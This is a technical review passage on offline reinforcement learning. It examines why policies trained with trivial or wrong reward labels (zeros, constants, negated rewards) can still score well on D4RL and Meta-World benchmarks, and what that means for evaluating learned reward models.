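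On hopper-medium-expert, the policy trained on zero rewards should have been equivalent to behavior cloning, but its return was about a sixth of that of Fu and colleagues' behavior-cloned policy. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different data releases and settings. Shin and colleagues report choosing the number of training iterations so that the policy would converge, so the cause of the low returns is unclear.

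But weak training does not explain every tie. Shin and colleagues repeated the test with CQL and with two algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) and BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). Each cell below gives the returns with true rewards, the constant and zeros, in that order.

| Algorithm | halfcheetah-expert | halfcheetah-medium-replay | maze2d-medium |
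|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 468 / 511 / 493 | 4138 / 3935 / 3830 | 134.6 / 30.5 / 34.5 |
| BCQ | 64 / 116 / −32 | 3400 / 2659 / 3185 | 106.6 / 23.3 / 28.5 |
| BEAR | 11,329 / 11,269 / 10,628 | 4998 / 3920 / 4283 | 18.6 / 29.8 / 22.5 |
| CQL | 258 / 46 / 3547 | 5603 / 1145 / −512 | 107.9 / 34.3 / 19.6 |

BEAR on halfcheetah-expert supports the claim about expert data much better than AWR does. Its policy scores 94 on D4RL's scale when trained with true rewards and 88, the average score of the recordings, when trained with zeros. BCQ shows a similar pattern on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where it earned 10,906 with true rewards and 11,030 with zeros. The policies trained with zeros came close to expert level even though their labels contained no information about the task.

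CQL on halfcheetah-expert is harder to interpret. Its return was fourteen times as high with zero rewards as with true rewards, but both returns were far below the expert's. Unstable training seems a more likely explanation than any benefit from zero rewards.

On halfcheetah-medium-replay, how much a high return reveals about a reward model depends on the algorithm. With AWR, training on zero labels gives 93% of the true-reward return, so a high return would be little evidence that the reward model is good. With CQL, training on zero labels produces a policy worse than a random one, so a high return could be strong evidence.

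BEAR is also the exception on maze2d-medium. Trained with the true rewards, it earned 18.6, less than the random policy's 44.8. If an algorithm can't learn to reach the goal with the true reward, we can't judge a reward model by the algorithm's low return with a learned one. So maze2d-medium is a good test of reward models with AWR, BCQ or CQL, but a poor one with BEAR, at least in the configuration that Shin and colleagues used.

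### Why a constant is not the same as zero

On Hopper, constant and zero labels gave different policies, even though constant labels seem as uninformative as zeros. On hopper-random, the policy trained with constant labels earned a return of 129.8, compared with 29.1 for zeros. That gap is only about 3% of the Hopper expert's return of 3,234, but constant labels did better than zeros on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, they did better on three datasets and worse on two.

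Shin and colleagues trace the difference to falls. AWR rates a recorded action by the rewards that came after it. Suppose every reward is 1 and the discount is 0.99. The total is 63.4 for an action followed by 100 more steps and 18.2 for one followed by a fall after 20 steps. AWR copies the action with the higher total more strongly, so the policy learns to stay upright. If every reward is zero, both totals are zero and AWR copies both actions equally.

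Falling does not end a HalfCheetah episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021) lists the episode length as 1,000 steps, so a constant reward gives AWR little basis for preferring one action to another. On halfcheetah-random, policies trained on the two trivial labels earned −49.4 and −48.3.

The choice of trivial label can therefore change what an experiment appears to show. On hopper-random, the five learned rewards scored 65 to 87, while zeros scored 10 and the constant scored 106. All five seem to have learned something useful when compared with zeros, but they did worse than the constant. The constant is the fairer comparison for judging whether the reward model learned anything from the preferences, because a policy can learn to stay upright without them.

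Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had already met this problem when training policies in a simulator. Their paper, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator network learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. They left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5 for every state and action, so a common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, gave the learner about 0.69 at every step. Without seeing any demonstrations, the learner reached a return of around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behaviour cloning. The caution of offline algorithms cannot explain this result, because the learner could try actions in the simulator rather than work from a fixed dataset. The researchers concluded that this kind of reward makes it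 hard to attribute a policy's performance to what the discriminator learned.

The same formula fails when the task is to finish quickly. In a simulated task where a robot arm must reach a block in as few steps as possible, the learner failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, because when every reward is positive, delaying the end of the episode increases the total. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues corrected this bias by also learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode.

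*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until ten steps have passed, or enter the third and end the episode early. One version of the task gives a reward of +1 at every step, and the other gives −1. Two implementations of an adversarial imitation method matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random in the −1 version, while a third implementation of the same method showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator with only one version would have judged some implementations excellent and others useless, and would have reached the opposite verdict with the other version.

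Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward model from preferences. Across 15 seeds, its results ranged from expert level to random. In this task, all segments of the same length have the same true return, so comparing them provides no information and the reward model keeps its initial values. The policy is perfect if those values happen to favour the right choice, so the expert scores came from reward models that had learned nothing.

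Shin and colleagues cite this work for a broader claim, that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate policies on standard benchmarks. Freire and colleagues experiment on small diagnostic tasks, so their results show how this can happen but not how often. The Hopper result with the untrained discriminator is more direct evidence, because Hopper is a standard benchmark.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, noticed that the end of an episode gives the agent information about the task even if it never sees a reward. In their robot tasks, they stopped ending episodes when the robot fell and instead added a penalty to the true reward. The reward model had to learn this penalty from preference comparisons. D4RL's Hopper still ends episodes when the robot falls, so an offline learner can get this information from any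 positive constant reward.

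## Why a cautious offline learner can succeed with the wrong reward

Two mechanisms can explain why policies trained with all-zero rewards sometimes come close to expert level. The simpler one is imitation, since some offline algorithms copy the recorded actions when the rewards are uninformative. The other is a *survival instinct* that comes from pessimism. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows that pessimism biases a learner toward policies that stay within the data support over the long run, and that on some datasets these policies also do well at the true task. This can produce a much better policy than imitation, which only roughly matches the recorded behavior.

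### Copying the recordings

AWR works in two steps. It first fits a value $V(s)$ to the returns that followed each recorded state. It then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],\qquad A(s,a)=R(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the total reward recorded after action $a$ in state $s$. This is the form in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), which introduced the algorithm. It divides by $\beta$ where the earlier formula multiplied, so here a small $\beta$ makes the advantages count for more.

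Now set every reward to zero. Every $R(s,a)$ is zero, so the fitted $V(s)$ is zero and so is every advantage. The weights are all $\exp(0)=1$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

This is the objective of behaviour cloning, whatever the value of $\beta$. Shin and colleagues give this derivation to explain their own results. It means that when an AWR policy trained with zero rewards is good, this is due to the quality of the recordings and not to survival.

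IQL reaches the same point by a longer route. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out its three losses:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\alpha-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big]$$

$$L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first loss fits $Q$ to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second fits $V$ to the $Q$-values of the recorded actions, but with $\alpha=0.9$ it penalizes setting $V$ too low nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount. If a state has two equally common actions with $Q$-values of 0 and 1, the best $V$ is 0.9 rather than the average, 0.5. The third loss trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

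With zero rewards, the first loss moves every $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma V(s')$. Suppose the highest state value were a positive number $M$. Then no $Q$ could exceed $\gamma M$. $V$ never exceeds the largest $Q$ in its state, so no state's value could exceed $\gamma M$, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out negative values. So $Q$ and $V$ are zero everywhere, the weights are all 1, and IQL also becomes behaviour cloning.

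This describes IQL after it has converged. A network starts with arbitrary values, and at a discount of 0.99 each full round of updates shrinks them by only about 1%, so a real run can differ from cloning. On the medium Hopper data, Li and colleagues report similar scores, 53.1 for IQL with zero rewards and 53.3 for cloning. On the expert data the scores were 66.7 and 110.6, and the gap has to do with how they prepared the data.

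A constant reward also reduces AWR to cloning, unless some recordings from the same state end earlier than others. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 per step, the action that kept the robot upright had a return of 63.4 and the one that led to a fall had 18.2. If the two are equally common, $V$ is 40.8 and the advantages are 22.6 and −22.6. With $\beta=20$, the weights are 3.1 and 0.32, so AWR copies the first action almost ten times as strongly as the second. If the constant is −1, the advantages change sign and AWR favors the action that led to the fall by the same ratio. Neither case requires pessimism, because the information comes from when the recorded episodes end.

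### Two runs and a penalty for leaving the data

Imitation cannot explain all of Li and colleagues' results, because some policies scored more than twice the average of the recordings they were trained on. The medium Hopper recordings average 44.3. On these recordings, adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), a pessimistic algorithm, produced policies that scored 94.0 when trained with every reward set to zero and 91.5 when trained with negated rewards.

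Suppose, for example, that an episode has ten steps and a pessimistic learner values every step outside the data at −1. It must choose between run A, which leaves the data after three steps, perhaps because the robot was about to fall and the recording stopped, and run B, which stays in the data for all ten. The true reward is 0.1 per step, but the labels are negated, so each recorded step counts as −0.1.

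- Run A is worth 3 × (−0.1) + 7 × (−1) = −7.3.
- Run B is worth 10 × (−0.1) = −1.0.

The learner correctly picks B, which earns 1.0 in true reward, while A earns 0.3 before it leaves the data. The negated labels favour A by 0.7 because its total is less negative, but the learner penalises A by 7 for its seven steps outside the data. It makes the same choice with other labels.

| Labels on recorded steps | Value of run A | Value of run B | Choice |
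|---|---|---|---|
| true, 0.1 | −6.7 | 1.0 | B |
| zero | −7.0 | 0.0 | B |
| random, averaging 0.5 | −5.5 | 5.0 | B |
| negated, −0.1 | −7.3 | −1.0 | B |

Now suppose both runs last all ten steps, with true totals of 8 and 2. Neither run leaves the data, so the penalty no longer separates them. Negated labels give −8 and −2, so the learner picks the run with the true total of 2. Zero labels give a tie, so the learner may pick either. The reward model now has to rank the two runs correctly, whereas any of these labels would have led to the right choice in the first pair.

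### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a five-by-five grid. An agent has 20 steps in which it can move forward or turn left or right. It receives +1 when it first reaches a key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for each other action on the way. Once it reaches the key, it stays there for the remaining steps. The dataset contains 500 episodes, with 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, or when it has not reached the key after 19 steps, so only successful episodes run to full length.

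Behaviour cloning fails here, with a return of −1.19. The cloned policy takes the most common recorded action in each state, and where the two routes split, 400 episodes go to the lava and 100 to the key. A cloned policy that matched the recorded proportions would still take the lava route about four times in five. Every action on that route is in the data, and cloning does not account for the recordings ending a few steps later.

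The pessimistic learner in this experiment, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last time step. For each recorded state and action, it averages the label plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Any state-action pair not recorded at that time step gets a floor value, which Li and colleagues set below the lowest return possible under the labels. The lava episodes stop at the lava, so no recorded action continues from there, and PEVI gives that state the floor value. The successful episodes continue to the end, so they avoid the floor value. PEVI reached the key with a return of 0.92, the best possible, whether the labels were true, zero, random or negated.

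The floor has to be low enough for the learner to choose the key despite the negated labels. Those labels give +1 for touching the lava and −1 for reaching the key, and the eight small negative rewards on the way to the key become +0.08 in total. If we ignore the count penalties, the route to the key is worth −0.92. With a floor of −3, the lava route is worth about 1 − 3 = −2, so the learner goes to the key. With a floor of −1, the lava route is worth about 0, so the learner goes into the lava.

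### The problem that pessimism solves

Li and colleagues describe the survival instinct as the solution to an optimisation problem with a constraint. Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the probability of a state and action in the data, and $\tilde r$ for the labels, right or wrong. Let $J_f(\pi)$ be the average discounted total of a function $f$ when policy $\pi$ runs in the environment. Define a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that is 1 if $\mu(s,a)=0$ and 0 otherwise, so that it counts steps outside the data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves

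$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_\mu}(\pi)\le 0$$

The cost is never negative, so the constraint means that the policy never leaves the data. The algorithm searches the policies that satisfy this constraint for the one with the highest return under the labels. It doesn't need to contain the constraint explicitly, because assigning low values outside the data has the same effect.

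Proposition 1 makes this precise. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the exact solution and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the algorithm learns. Under some regularity conditions, with high probability,

$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger)-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)\le\iota\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{c_\mu}(\hat\pi)\le\iota$$

for a small number $\iota$ that shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. In words, the learned policy does almost as well under the labels as any policy that stays in the data, and it rarely leaves the data itself. The second part is a statement about whole trajectories. The cloned policy in the grid violates it, although every action it takes up to the lava is in the data.

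The proof starts from the fact that two reward functions that agree on every recorded step can't be told apart using the dataset. Li and colleagues call an algorithm *admissible* if its policy has small regret under every reward function that matches the labels on the data and doesn't fall below some limit elsewhere. Pessimistic algorithms can achieve this because they optimize for the worst case among these functions.

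One such function is $\tilde r-\lambda c_\mu$, which matches the labels on the data and charges a fine of $\lambda$ for each step outside it. The policy $\pi^\dagger$ never pays the fine. If the learned policy's regret against $\pi^\dagger$ under this function is at most $E$, then

$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger)-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)+\lambda J_{c_\mu}(\hat\pi)\le E$$

The fine cannot be negative, so the regret under the labels alone is also at most $E$. That gives the first half of the proposition. For the second, suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1. The learned policy can then beat $\pi^\dagger$ under the labels by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, and rearranging gives

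$$J_{c_\mu}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{E+2/(1-\gamma)}{\lambda}$$

With a discount of 0.99, $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, so a penalty of 20,000 reduces that term's contribution to 0.01. Li and colleagues' proof replaces this crude bound with a measure of how much labelled return a policy could gain by straying slightly from the data.

A larger penalty raises the largest values the algorithm must allow for. In the bound that Li and colleagues prove for ATAC, $E$ grows in proportion to those values and shrinks with the cube root of the number of transitions, so doubling the values requires eight times as much data to keep the bound the same.

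The proof of admissibility covers nine algorithms, in problems with finitely many states and actions. One is MOReL, which learns a model of the environment from the data. Where the models that fit the data disagree too much, it assumes the agent gets a large negative reward and is stuck for good. AWR, BCQ, BEAR, CQL and IQL are not among the nine. The list is not meant to be complete, so these five may still have a survival instinct, but the theorem does not establish it.

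### Positive data bias

Staying in the data is useful only if the policies that do so are good at the task. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias* and define it relative to a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible labels. Let $\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the set of policies that solve the constrained problem for labels $\tilde r$ to within $\delta$. The data is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, for every $\delta\ge 0$,

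$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\;\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

where $J$ is the true return and $\pi^*$ the best policy. In words, take the most harmful labels in the class, and then the worst policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for them. Its true regret is still no more than about $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ means a strong bias, and if $\epsilon$ is zero the bias is infinite.

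In the two-run example, $\epsilon$ is 0 for the first pair with all the labels in the table, because only run B stays in the data. For the second pair, $\epsilon$ is 6 if the class includes negated labels, and 0 if every label in the class ranks the runs correctly. The bias therefore depends on both the data and the class of labels.

Nearly correct labels are one way to satisfy the definition. Li and colleagues show that if the labels differ from the true reward by at most $\epsilon_1$ on every recorded state and action, apart from potential-based shaping, then $\epsilon$ is at most $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a regret of up to 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. Errors outside the data do not affect this bound, however large they are.

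Expert data has a positive bias whatever the reward labels are. If the best policy produced all the recordings, the learner can stay in the data only by acting as that policy did. If a deterministic but imperfect expert produced them, $\epsilon$ is the expert's regret. Imitation and survival lead to the same behaviour on such data, so we cannot tell from a good result which of them produced it.

A cloned policy and a pessimistic offline learner differ if the expert sometimes acts randomly. Suppose a skilled driver makes a disastrous turn 1% of the time, and the recording continues afterwards. A cloned policy also makes the turn about 1% of the time, which may be tolerable. But because the turn is in the data, a pessimistic learner trained with negated reward labels can make it at every opportunity.

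The third source is *length bias*, in which longer recordings are closer to optimal. For episodes of at most $H$ steps, it is enough that every full-length recording earns a true return within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's. The shorter recordings can be arbitrarily bad, and there can be many more of them, as in the grid. On the paper's accompanying web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, Li, Misra and colleagues point out that ordinary habits of data collection create this bias. People reset a robot that is making no progress, because their time is limited, and stop one that is about to damage itself.

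The medium Hopper data has a strong length bias. Its recordings last 457 steps on average and score 44.3. If score were proportional to length, a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about 97. The ATAC policy trained on zero rewards kept the robot up for almost 1,000 steps and scored 94.0, so survival accounts for nearly all of its improvement over the recordings.

Surviving earns a lower score with the medium-replay data, which comes from many policies of different skill. PSPI, another of the nine admissible algorithms, kept the hopper up for all 1,000 steps with negated labels but scored only 31.0. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point per step for staying up, and 1,000 points is about 31% of the expert's return, so the robot probably moved forward very little. The survival instinct worked as the theory predicts, but the data contained a way to survive without doing the task.

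### Theorem 1

The main theorem combines the two ingredients. Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1, the data is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for the class they come from, the algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic, and the coverage and regularity conditions hold. Then, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the data by step }t\big)\le\iota$$

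The first line bounds the learned policy's true regret by about $\epsilon$, whichever labels from the class it was trained on. The second implies a low probability that the policy has left the data, averaged over time with more weight on early steps. If the data contains only safe states, the policy is therefore likely to remain safe, even when the labels reward unsafe states.

Li and colleagues call offline learning *doubly robust* because it can find a near-optimal policy if either the labels are correct or the data has a positive bias. This helps someone who wants a working policy, but it makes a reward model harder to judge, because a high return could come from correct labels or from the bias in the data.

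### How pessimistic is pessimistic enough?

In a ten-step problem without randomness, a penalty of 21 for each step outside the data is always enough to keep the learner within it. Labels between −1 and 1 can make the returns of two policies differ by at most 20, so the penalty for even one step outside outweighs any gain from the labels. Randomness can make a larger penalty necessary. If an otherwise attractive action leads out of the data only once in a hundred tries, the expected penalty is only a hundredth of the full penalty for each step then spent outside, and the full penalty must be correspondingly larger to deter the learner.

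How pessimistic an algorithm is depends on its settings. Li and colleagues tuned these separately for each dataset and each type of label. They tried up to four combinations of settings on two random seeds, kept the one with the best true score, and reported its results on ten new seeds. Someone without access to the true reward could not make this choice. The scores for wrong labels are therefore closer to a best case than to what one fixed setting would give.

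The best settings for ATAC agree with the theory. ATAC has a coefficient, tuned over 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and smaller values give pessimism more weight relative to consistency with the labels. The best value was 1 or less on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets for walking robots when the labels were negated, compared with eight when the rewards were true. More misleading labels seem to need more pessimism, as the example with the floor value suggests.

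### Does the data cover a good policy?

Li and colleagues assume that the data covers the optimal policy:

$$\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}<\infty$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy visits a state and action. The ratio is infinite if that policy does anything that never occurs in the data. Jiang and Xie call it single-policy coverage when the data has to cover only the optimal policy, and all-policy coverage when the data has to cover every policy one might consider.

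Taken literally, the assumption probably fails for the medium Hopper data, since data from a half-trained policy is unlikely to include everything the best possible policy would do. The formal version of the theorem requires only that some policy can stay in the data, and any gap between such policies and the optimum becomes part of $\epsilon$. That gap can be small in Hopper because a full-length run at medium speed already scores well.

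The theory assumes that the algorithm can find a policy that survives if one exists, but this can be difficult in practice. A neural network that controls a robot with continuous states never encounters exactly the same state twice, so it has to generalise from recordings of nearby states, and it may fail.

### What happened to the falls

Whenever Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards in Hopper and Walker2d, they also removed the terminal transitions, the recorded steps in which the robot falls.

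Suppose the data in the two-run example records run A's fall after three steps as a true end of the episode, with zero reward from then on. Run A then no longer leaves the data. With negated labels it is worth −0.3, against −1.0 for run B, so the learner chooses to fall. In Li and colleagues' terms, the terminal flag adds a state to the data in which the agent can remain forever, so falling becomes a way to survive. Removing the final step puts the fall outside the data again. Li and colleagues also had a technical reason for removing it, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of a real next state when an episode ends.

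Comparing wrong labels without falls to true rewards with falls changes both the rewards and whether the data include falls. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also trained on the true rewards with the falls removed. The table gives normalised scores.

| Algorithm and dataset | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zeros, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper-medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
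| ATAC, hopper-expert | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 |
| IQL, hopper-expert | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

ATAC's scores hardly change, so the explanation by survival holds up well for it on these datasets. CQL and IQL behave differently. CQL on walker2d-medium does just as badly with the true reward once the falls are gone, so the loss of the terminal transitions is enough to explain its drop between the first and last columns, which could otherwise look like extreme sensitivity to the reward. Without the falls, IQL on hopper-expert even does better with zeros than with the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable without terminal signals, which would also explain why IQL with zeros fell so far short of cloning on this dataset.

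They do not report the remaining combination, wrong labels with the falls kept, which is what a researcher gets by relabelling D4RL with a poor reward model and changing nothing else. Such a model could make falling attractive if its outputs are mostly negative.

### When the data favours the wrong behaviour

Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset can also favour behaviour the user doesn't want, and then even the correct reward will not lead to the right behaviour. A modified version of the two-run example shows this. Run A completes the task in three steps, with a true reward of 1 for each, and the recording stops there without marking success. Run B wanders for all ten steps and earns 0.1 for each. With correct labels, a learner that values each missing step at −1 scores run A at 3 − 7 = −4 and run B at 1.0, so it picks B, although A has three times the true return.

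Double robustness does not rule this out, even though the labels are correct, because it requires the data to cover the optimal policy for the whole episode, and here the coverage stops after three steps. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their goal-reaching experiments by marking success as a terminal state, so that an agent that reaches the goal counts as remaining in the data.

An evaluator who used the unmarked recordings would give a perfect reward model a low score. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social bias, warning that an offline learner can reproduce gender or racial bias in its data and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct it.

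## Which datasets and algorithms respond to the reward

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which wrong labels still lead to good policies, but it doesn't show how often real benchmarks meet them. Li and colleagues tested this by training about 16,000 agents, most of them on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 datasets from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

Li and colleagues trained with the true reward and with three kinds of wrong label: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign flipped. Two of their five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, and two others, IQL and CQL, are popular in practice. The fifth, Decision Transformer, learns to predict the next recorded action from the last 20 steps and the return still to come. At test time the user asks for a high return, and the network outputs the actions that accompanied such returns in the data.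 Li and colleagues asked for a return drawn from the best tenth of the recordings, as measured by the training labels.

### One dataset of each kind

The table gives D4RL scores for four datasets. Each cell lists the scores with true, zero, random and negated rewards, in that order, averaged over ten seeds with 50 test episodes each.

| | hopper-medium | walker2d-expert | hopper-medium-replay | halfcheetah-medium-expert |
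|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 44.3 | 107.1 | 15.0 | 64.4 |
| Cloning | 53.3 | 108.3 | 26.7 | 67.9 |
| ATAC | 84.8 / 94.0 / 92.3 / 91.5 | 110.2 / 108.0 / 107.1 / 107.8 | 101.5 / 65.7 / 77.2 / 48.1 | 91.5 / 46.4 / 44.9 / 41.0 |
| PSPI | 94.5 / 88.4 / 92.7 / 89.4 | 109.3 / 107.9 / 102.1 / 107.8 | 101.4 / 32.4 / 46.9 / 31.0 | 86.7 / 52.6 / 49.8 / 42.2 |
| IQL | 57.4 / 53.1 / 59.0 / 63.0 | 110.9 / 108.4 / 103.0 / 108.3 | 61.0 / 16.5 / 1.5 / 3.5 | 94.8 / 56.5 / 70.8 / 37.9 |
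| CQL | 85.0 / 55.0 / 36.9 / 89.0 | 108.3 / 108.2 / 108.0 / 108.1 | 79.7 / 1.9 / 7.6 / 5.8 | 75.2 / 81.2 / 69.6 / 42.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 / 63.5 / 63.3 / 62.6 | 109.0 / 108.9 / 109.0 / 109.0 | 84.0 / 60.7 / 67.8 / 68.8 | 78.8 / 81.1 / 79.6 / 78.3 |

On hopper-medium, which has a strong length bias, ATAC and PSPI benefit most from the survival instinct. With zero rewards, PSPI's policy stayed upright for 898 steps and IQL's for 539. ATAC and PSPI scored around twice the recordings' average whichever wrong reward labels they were trained on, so a score of 90 here with either algorithm would not be evidence of a reward model's quality.

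On walker2d-expert, every algorithm scored above 100 with every label. The recordings themselves average 107.1, so copying them is enough.

The reward labels matter much more on hopper-medium-replay, whose recordings come from many policies of varying skill. With true rewards, ATAC scores 101.5 on this dataset, up from 84.8 on hopper-medium. With zero rewards, its score falls from 94.0 to 65.7. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) recommends prioritising broad coverage over near-optimal behaviour when collecting data, while Li and colleagues warn that diverse data can hurt when good rewards are unavailable. The ATAC results are consistent with both, and the wider gap between true and zero rewards makes hopper-medium-replay more useful for testing a reward model.

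Every episode in halfcheetah-medium-expert lasts 1,000 steps, so survival can't separate good recordings from bad ones. In D4RL's separate datasets, the medium recordings average 40.7 and the expert recordings average 88.1. The mixture averages 64.4, halfway between. ATAC scored 91.5 with true rewards, close to the expert half, and 41.0 with negated rewards, close to the medium half, so which half it followed seems to have depended on the reward labels.

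Decision Transformer's score hardly changes with the reward labels on three of the four datasets, so an evaluator who trains it on those datasets will learn very little about the reward model. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels matter little because the algorithm does not explicitly maximise returns. When every reward is labelled zero, every return is zero, so the requested return carries no information and the network imitates the recorded actions, using the last 20 steps as context. That context may explain why it scored 60.7 with zero rewards on hopper-medium-replay, where ordinary cloning scored 26.7. The recent steps could help it identify which of the many recorded policies it is following and keep imitating that one.

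### How much the missing falls explain

The Hopper and Walker2d columns overstate the effect of the labels for CQL and IQL, because the runs with the true reward included the recorded falls, but the runs with wrong labels did not. Without the falls, training on the true reward in hopper-medium-replay gives scores of 99.4 for ATAC and 99.1 for PSPI, so the large gaps between their true-reward and wrong-label scores remain. IQL drops to 6.1 and CQL to 4.4, both below their best scores with trivial labels.

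CQL shows the same pattern. Li and colleagues write that CQL with wrong rewards fails almost completely on all the Walker2d datasets, but in their results it scored 108 on walker2d-expert with every label. On the other four, it scored at most 4.3 with zeros or random labels, but it also scored at most 2.1 when trained on the true reward without falls. Across all ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, CQL trained on the true reward without falls never beat the better of zeros and random labels by more than 0.1 points.

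We therefore can't determine from these experiments how sensitive CQL is to the reward on the ordinary Hopper and Walker2d data, which includes the falls. The HalfCheetah results don't have this problem.

### Robot arms that stop when they succeed

Meta-World has a different kind of length bias. For each of 15 tasks, such as opening a door or inserting a peg, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with noise added to its actions. They marked success as terminal, so the data runs out only for failed attempts, which are cut off at 500 steps. They tested the trained policies on 50 goals absent from the data.

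On the peg task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zeros and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. The 92% is the most surprising because negated rewards can favor failure. The true reward lies between −1 and 0 per step, so the negated reward lies between 0 and 1, and a failed attempt can accumulate it for 500 steps while a successful one stops early.

The settings for ATAC show how pessimism can outweigh the reward a failed attempt collects before the cut-off. With a discount of 0.998, 500 steps at a reward of 1 are worth 316. The settings allow values as low as −1,000. If the learner assigns that value to whatever follows the cut-off, it contributes −368 after discounting. The failed attempt is then worth at most 316 − 368 = −52, which is less than a successful attempt, worth at least 0.

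This bias comes from how the researchers recorded the data. The original Meta-World does not end an episode at success, so every attempt lasts 500 steps. Li and colleagues note that such data generally has no positive bias.

The reward labels mattered on some tasks. On hand-insert, ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with true rewards and 36% with all rewards set to zero. On other tasks, the learning algorithm was the problem. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded only 72% of the time even with true rewards, while behavior cloning succeeded 88% of the time.

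### Sensitivity belongs to a pairing

Whether the reward matters on a given dataset depends on the algorithm. On halfcheetah-random, CQL scored 30.7 with true rewards and 1.0 with zeros, while ATAC scored 2.2 with both. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored 91.5 with true rewards and 46.4 with zeros, while CQL did slightly better with zeros, at 81.2 against 75.2. An evaluator choosing between these two algorithms would need CQL to test a reward model on the first dataset and ATAC to test it on the second.

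The same thing happens on Meta-World. On the door-opening task, ATAC succeeded every time with either true rewards or zero rewards, whereas CQL succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 7% with zero rewards.

Researchers nevertheless describe sensitivity as a property of the data. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which evaluates its method on a different collection of Meta-World recordings, says that these datasets are "not learnable with incorrect rewards". Researchers can establish that only for particular algorithms, and a new, more pessimistic algorithm might learn from the datasets even with incorrect rewards.

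The effect of the reward may depend on how an algorithm is implemented. Li and colleagues also ran CQL with an extra hidden layer and a slightly different form of policy. They judged the two versions similar overall, but on the door task the second version succeeded 47% of the time with true rewards and 29% with zeros, a gap of 18 points compared with 75 for the first. The standard errors for the second version are around 15 points, so some of that difference may be chance.

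CQL's results on halfcheetah-medium-replay also differ between research groups. Shin and colleagues' returns convert to D4RL scores of about 47 with true rewards and −2 with all rewards set to zero, while Li and colleagues report 48.2 and 34.2. The true-reward scores are close, but training on zeros produced a useless policy in the first study and roughly matched behavior cloning (35.9) in the second. A likely cause is the strength of the pessimism, which Li and colleagues set a thousand times higher for zeros than for the true reward. The two groups may also have used different releases of the data. A reward model that scored 34 would look like a clear success compared with the first study's zero-reward score, but no better than the second's.

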